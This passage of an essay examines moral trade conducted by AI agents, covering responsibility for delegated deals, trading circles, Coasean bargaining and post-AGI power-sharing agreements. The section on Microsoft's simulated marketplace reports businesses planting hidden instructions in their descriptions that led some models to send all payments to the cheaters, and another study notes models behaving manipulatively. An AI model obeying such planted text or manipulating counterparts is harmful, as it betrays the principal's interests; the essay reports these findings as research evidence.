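People can also trade conduct for conduct rather than for money. These trades are much more equal, because everyone eats about the same number of meals and each voter has one vote. A network could build on this with a version of Ord's special currency that people could earn by doing things that others value morally, but could not buy with dollars. A rich vegetarian would then have no more to spend than anyone else. But people would be tempted to sell the currency for dollars, and the system would exclude donations, which are the easiest concessions to verify.

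The problem is most serious when one side is desperate. Suppose Elena is about to lose her home, and the factory owner offers to pay her rent instead of helping refugees. Sandel's worry about coercion then fully applies, even though the owner hasn't threatened her and the deal leaves her better off. Sandel points out that whether a sale is wrong is separate from whether the law should ban it, and banning this one might leave Elena homeless. But the owner could instruct their agent not to buy people's convictions when they are in trouble, as a decent owner would want to.

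### Deals the principal never saw

Most of these objections would apply even if people did all the negotiating themselves. Delegation also raises the question of who is answerable for a bad compromise. Margalit thinks we should judge people more by their compromises than by their ideals, because ideals describe what we would like to be and "compromises tell us who we are". Suppose Elena discovers that her agent accepted the owner's offer a year ago, when she was ill and not protesting anyway. The deal may seem to reveal nothing about her, because she didn't make it herself.

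Williams's discussion of Jim suggests otherwise. If Jim refuses to shoot, the soldiers kill twenty people, but Williams denies that Jim makes this happen, because the soldiers act on their own intentions and projects. Elena's agent, by contrast, has the job of carrying out her projects. As long as it does that, no one with separate aims takes the responsibility from her. She therefore has less of an excuse than Jim, although she knew less about what was happening.

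She has a better excuse if the agent departed from her aims. If she told it never to bargain over the protests and it did so anyway, most of the fault lies with whoever built or operated it. The most common case will probably be in between, where she gave it a vague instruction such as "do as much good as you can" and never checked what it did. People who appoint a careless human representative and ignore the reports are partly to blame, and the same seems true when the representative is software. Margalit warns against agreeing "even passively" to the worst kinds of compromise, and leaving a standing instruction unreviewed is a form of passive agreement.

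Elena might have something to answer for even if she deserves no blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be obtuse to tell him not to feel bad because it wasn't his fault. Williams called this agent-regret, regret not only that something happened but that one did it oneself. Elena is less directly involved in the deal than the driver is in the accident, but the agent acted in her name. It would therefore be reasonable for her to take responsibility, without admitting guilt, by ending the deal, explaining herself to the other protesters and perhaps helping the charity find other money.

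It is less clear whether people's convictions would weaken if their agents made all the concessions. Aristotle's account of habit gives some reason to worry. He argued that we become brave by doing brave things, and we may likewise learn what we value by making hard choices about it. Someone whose agent settles every conflict gets no such practice. She might say she cares about peace, refugees and animals without ever discovering which matters most to her.

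But people might also become more rigid, since someone who never has to make a concession may never have to consider the other side's reasons. In Margalit's view, a full compromise can show that we recognise our opponent's point of view, especially when we could have driven a harder bargain. Two agents can split the difference in seconds, but Rebecca and Christopher would not come to respect each other's views on guns just because each received a notice that $1,000 had gone to Oxfam.

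Researchers could test how delegation affects people's moral convictions by having agents trade for two groups over several months. One group would decide on every concession, and the other would see only the results. If delegation weakens convictions, the second group should become willing to make larger concessions for smaller returns. If it makes people rigid, that group should become less willing to trade and think worse of those who disagree with them.

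Until someone runs that test, it may be best to divide the work between agent and principal according to what the principal would give up. *The ethics of compromise* quotes the philosophers Lepora and Goodin, who hold that a person is compromising only if they have to choose among things they care about on principle. By that standard, Paul gives up a convenience when he stops eating meat, and his agent could handle most of the details. Elena would be giving up one principle for another, so her agent should let her decide and tell her what she would lose, even if it is sure that she would say yes.

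## What changes when very many agents trade

If millions of people had agents, Victoria's agent could look for partners among all of them and join deals that need more than two people.

### Trading in a circle

Iris wants people to stop eating meat, Tom wants them to stop drinking alcohol, and Omar wants them to stop using proprietary software. Iris drinks wine, Tom uses proprietary software, and Omar eats meat. None of them does anything else the others mind. Each would lose 2 points by giving up their own habit and gain 6 if the person whose habit they object to gave it up.

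Iris, Tom and Omar would all gain if each of them changed a habit, but no two of them can make a deal. Iris could stop drinking for Tom, but he is already a vegetarian and has nothing to offer her. Tom could switch software for Omar, but Omar never drinks. Omar could give up meat for Iris, but she already uses only open-source programs.

| Change | Iris | Tom | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris stops drinking | −2 | +6 | 0 |
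| Tom switches software | 0 | −2 | +6 |
| Omar gives up meat | +6 | 0 | −2 |
| All three | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Each pair lacks what economists call a coincidence of wants, where each side has what the other wants. Money usually solves this problem, since Tom could pay Iris, who could pay Omar, who could pay Tom. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* discusses whether agents could do without money by searching through everybody's wants at once. According to a later post on the same blog, *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, agents in experiments didn't form markets spontaneously and needed money to trade efficiently. Moral traders may still need to trade in circles, because some people who would happily swap habits would be insulted by an offer of cash.

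Circles become much more common as a network grows. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that one person could easily do something that another wants. Among 100 people, we would expect less than one workable pair and less than one workable circle of three. Among 1,000 people, we would expect about 50 pairs and 332 circles. Many of these would overlap, since Omar can give up meat only once. But someone with unusual concerns would have a much better chance of finding a deal.

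Closed platforms could eliminate most of these opportunities. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that platforms may stop their agents from communicating with outsiders to keep users locked in. If the 1,000 people were split evenly among ten closed platforms, we would expect only about five pairs and three circles in total.

Economists have procedures for finding circles of trades. In one, called top trading cycles, everyone points to the person whose offer they want most. These choices always form at least one closed circle. The people in it trade and leave, and the rest point again. In the standard version, nobody can do better by lying about what they want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the theory behind such procedures largely holds for language models, although some models behaved manipulatively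 in a labour market.

Moral traders have a reason to lie that the standard version leaves out. If Omar gives up meat, Iris benefits no matter who he trades with. She could keep quiet, hope that another vegetarian makes the deal, and go on drinking wine.

Longer circles are also more likely to break. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping their promise for a year, a deal between two people has a 90 percent chance of surviving, a circle of three has an 86 percent chance, and a circle of ten has a 60 percent chance. If Omar drops out, Iris has no reason to stay sober, and Tom then has no reason to put up with his new software. Agents could replace Omar with another meat-eater who cares about software, which should be easier in a large network.

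### Small sums from many people

Scale also helps people pay for things that many of them value a little. Suppose it would cost $15,000 to restore a wetland. Birdwatchers want the habitat, a church believes in caring for creation, and climate campaigners want to store carbon. A thousand of these people would each give $20, so the project is worth $20,000 to them. If it cost $6 to find each person and get their agreement, organising the project would use up more than the $5,000 surplus, but agents might do the same work for pennies per person.

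This is closer to what Ord calls a local alliance than to moral trade, because the donors would have much the same reason to pool their money even if they shared one outlook. It becomes moral trade if, for example, the birdwatchers help pay for the church's soup kitchen in return.

The donors' agents could promise to pay only if the total reaches $15,000. That would protect donors from paying for a project that never happens, but they could still leave others to pay for it. Only 750 of the 1,000 donors have to pay, so each could claim to dislike wetlands and hope to be among the other 250. An agent that sought only the best terms for its principal might recommend this.

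Rothschild expects agents to enable large numbers of low-stakes transactions that would be impractical if a human had to take part. For example, Victoria's agent could pay a stranger 40 cents to choose beans over beef at lunch. The payment would be easy, but finding out whether the stranger was going to order beans anyway might cost more than 40 cents.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people would solve problems such as pollution by themselves if bargaining took little money or effort. Suppose a bakery's fumes do $300 of harm to a neighbour, and a filter would cost $200. If the bakery has the right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it $250 to install the filter. If the neighbour has the right to clean air, the bakery has to buy the filter itself. The filter goes in either way, and the law only affects who pays. But if the same harm is spread over 100 neighbours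 who each lose $3, nobody will bother to organise them.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks agents could change this. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines a delivery truck whose agent sees a higher price for entering a street where a child with asthma lives, and compares it with the cost of a detour. He also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and stating what payment they would accept for a factory's emissions. *The Coasean Singularity?* says, more cautiously, that only evidence can settle whether easier bargaining will leave people better off overall.

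The same reasoning applies to moral disagreements. Victoria couldn't afford to pay for barns instead of cages at the new egg factory, but 10,000 people who cared about hens might. The result would be Pareto efficient, but the hens' welfare would count only to the extent that the people bargaining for them were willing to pay.

### Holdouts

When a deal needs everyone's consent, each person has a reason to demand more. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, software would make the developer a single offer, and everyone would get the same price. Krier argues that nobody would then gain by overstating their minimum.

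That isn't true of the most reluctant homeowner. Suppose three neighbours would accept $10,000, $12,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $100,000 in total. If all three must agree and each gets the same price, that price has to be at least $30,000. The third neighbour can claim to need $33,000, and the developer will still pay. With 1,000 neighbours, paying everyone enough to satisfy the most reluctant one would make most projects unaffordable.

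Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim. At a rate of 1 percent, someone who said their consent was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would suit sacred values poorly, because a tribe that sincerely said no sum could buy its groves would owe the most.

### Who has to pay whom

Before anyone can bargain, the law has to assign initial rights. Eating meat is worth 0.25% of Victoria's income to Paul, and his giving it up is worth 3% of her income to her. Under present law, she has to pay him to give it up. If the law instead let vegetarians forbid others to eat meat unless compensated, Paul couldn't meet her price. He would give up meat either way, as Coase's argument predicts, but under the second law the poor would get nothing.

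Who holds a right at the start can also affect the outcome, as Krier acknowledges. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute for little money because he needs cash. People also typically demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, so the right may stay with whoever the law gave it to first. A village might refuse $1 million to let a developer cut down its ancient oak, yet be able to raise only $5,000 to save the tree if the developer already owned it.

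Krier would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them. That seems sensible for noise and parking, but for animals it means that bargaining starts from a law that already favors Paul. Krier also accepts that some things should never have a price, and would have the state forbid acts that could cause a catastrophe, such as a man-made pandemic.

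### Too many offers

Offers that take little effort to make can crowd a market. *The Coasean Singularity?* gives the example of job applications, where AI can write a customised cover letter with almost no effort. Employers may then get too many letters to read, and a letter is no longer evidence that the applicant is keen. Moral traders would lose a similar signal. A stranger who spent an evening writing to Victoria about giving up meat would probably mean it, but she could infer much less from a letter that an agent could send to 50,000 vegetarians.

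*The Coasean Singularity?* warns that one person may use agents to create many fake identities. Someone could invent 100 meat-eaters and get paid for each one who supposedly gives up meat, without changing their own diet. A network could require proof that each trader is a unique human, such as an iris scan, but such systems work well only if most people join them.

Strange Loop Canon simulated a market in which customers looked for contractors. When every customer had an agent, the contractors got five times as many requests, but their response rate fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, so they sent about a fifth as many replies in total as before. The net benefit to the market fell by 88 percent, and adding prices recovered most of the loss. Real contractors with agents of their own could presumably keep up better, so the simulation is better evidence of the kind of problem to expect than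 of its size.

Charging for messages would favour people with more money. A network for moral trade could instead give everyone the same small number of proposals to send each month. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, cites evidence that limiting or redirecting applications can undo the damage from congestion on matching platforms.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

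*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when they have many possible partners. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want empanadas, free parking and a low price. If a purchase lacked even one required item or amenity, it was worthless to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

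When a perfect search gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, though the leading models still beat a strategy of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

The agents did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Gemini contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results.

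The agents also tended to accept the first offer they got. Out of three proposals, they chose the first between 60 and 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant would have gained more from a faster agent than from better food.

Some businesses tried to cheat by advertising fake awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Hidden instructions often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

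These models are old, and current ones may well handle a longer list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the market's design caused part of the harm from extra choice. Moral trade would be harder in one respect, because ethical views are harder to state and interpret than a customer's request for parking.

A preference for the first offer would be especially bad for Victoria. The people who answer her fastest may be those who were about to give up meat anyway, since they have the least to think about. Her agent could avoid this by following a fixed rule to collect offers for a week before comparing them. A week's delay would matter very little in a deal that lasts a year.

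### Mistakes in a crowd

A wide search is less useful if agents describe their principals inaccurately. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a mathematical model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches among infinitely many other clones. If people differ in enough traits, even small errors about each trait add up, and the search gives worse matches than meeting just two people in person. Moral traders may be less affected than people looking for a spouse, because Iris needs to know only a few things about Omar.

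Hadfield and Koh also explain that errors in a large market cancel out if they are independent and don't lean in one direction. But millions of agents may run on the same few models. If one of those models tended to underrate how much people cared about fish, deals across the market would sacrifice fish too readily, and adding more traders wouldn't correct the error.

### Dividing the galaxies

The largest proposed gains are in the far future. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good society, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority built its utopia in the Milky Way and left all the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians, both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

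Suppose the majority starts with 90 percent of every galaxy, cares only about the Milky Way, and scores full control of it at 100. Without a deal, the majority scores 90 and the utilitarians score 10. The utilitarians can offer their tenth of the Milky Way in return for the majority's share of all the other galaxies. The majority's score then rises to 100, and the utilitarians' rises to almost 100 because they control all but one of a vast number of galaxies.

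Moorhouse and MacAskill expect other differences to create trades too. Some groups might want planets they can live on, while others might want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might be in a hurry or dislike risk. But disagreement about the future, a common reason for investors to trade, may become less important because superintelligent advice could reduce it.

The galaxy deal works because the majority eventually has all the galaxies it wants. If the majority also valued every extra galaxy as much as the last, it would have none it could give up with little loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views linear in resources and think that two parties who hold them would be unlikely to gain much from trade.

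Groups with different linear views can still gain from trade if the same resources can serve both views, as in the society that is both blissful and wise. Suppose two groups each have half the resources, so each can get 50 percent of its ideal alone. If a shared society would give each group 80 percent of its ideal, both should want to build it. If it would give each only 30 percent, they should use their resources separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the second case to be more common, because the best use of resources according to one linear view is likely to be very specific and nearly worthless according to another.

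People with similar linear views may make poor trading partners. Suppose two utilitarians both want as much happiness as possible but disagree about which kind of mind produces the most from a given amount of energy. Each wants every galaxy and thinks the other would waste it. This matters less today because both still want to cure the same diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such agreement to end once people have made the improvements that nearly everyone wants.

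### Starting power

When each side always wants more, the result depends heavily on what each started with. Suppose a shared society would again give each of two groups 80 percent of its ideal, and they can devote any share of their resources to it. The larger group uses the rest for its own ideal. The table shows how well each group does under the Nash bargaining solution, as a percentage of its ideal.

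| Smaller group's starting share | Smaller group after the deal | Larger group after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 25% | 93.8% |
| 30% | 75% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

In the first three rows, the smaller group does 2.5 times as well as it would without a deal, but it still gets very little. In the galaxy example, utilitarians who started with only 1 percent could get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority had no use for the other galaxies. A minority should therefore care about what the stronger side wants as well as how strong it is.

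Concentrated power is another problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view, and nobody can bargain for a view that has no resources behind it. Smaller inequalities could also build up. *Agentic Interactions* suggests that differences in people's ability to instruct agents could become a new source of inequality. Someone who got a slightly better result in each of 1,000 trades would have much more to bargain with in the next one.

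The method of making collective decisions also matters. Majority rule allows bans, and people may vote mainly to show loyalty to their group. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between giving everyone what they want and combining everyone's best guesses about what is right. Suppose everybody thinks there is a 40 percent chance that fish suffer, but nobody cares enough to bargain for them. Trading would leave the fish unprotected, while a panel that pooled people's judgments might protect them.

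### Deals made early

Timing also affects the terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that bargaining now might satisfy many people using few resources, because they first want limited things, such as comfort and security. Once those people are very rich, they may want ever more of whatever is left, so waiting could make them harder to trade with.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that some deals are possible only while people don't know the outcome, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

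The essay assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1, a difference of four tenfold increases, so an even chance of winning is worth the same as two guaranteed increases, or 100 units. The deal gives each side 5,000 units, and it would still appeal to both if one side's chance of winning were as high as 92 percent. But once one side has clearly won, it has no selfish reason to share.

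This deal is mostly insurance, since the two countries could want it even if they agreed about ethics. But it would leave two powers with different values, which could make moral trades later. Another of the essay's examples is itself a moral trade. Ava would be much more motivated to do good if objective moral facts existed, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on whether they do. Ben agrees to pay Ava if a future AI system concludes that such facts exist, and she agrees to pay him if it concludes they don't. They would first have to agree on which system to ask and how to word the question.

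The main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Ava may lose her bet and still think it was reasonable, or she may come to see that her reasons for making it were bad. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

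Forethought suggests several safeguards. To limit losses from foolish deals, the law could forbid people to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A court or a trusted AI system could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. Treaties could come up for review, as the Antarctic Treaty did after 30 years, but this would give each country a reason to race for the stronger position before the review.

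Enforcement would be harder still, because a country that pulled far ahead could ignore sanctions and damage to its reputation. Forethought's suggestions include having the two countries grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or having them build a joint force run by AI systems that would uphold the treaty against either of them. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that something like this could work, but nobody has tried it.

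The case for acting early is strongest for agreements that share power without settling how to use it. The two countries could prefer half the resources to a coin toss for all of them without knowing what a good future looks like, and each could keep reflecting afterwards. An early promise to fill distant galaxies with one particular kind of mind would give up the chance to reflect first. Ordinary moral trades like Victoria and Paul's can also be made before much reflection, since either friend can leave after a change of mind.

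But even the power-sharing deal depends on what the two sides want. If a country valued every unit of resources equally, an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 would be worth 5,000.5 units to it, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get by sharing. Leaders who wanted ever more of the universe would have almost nothing to gain from the treaty, unless it also spared them the losses of a fight.
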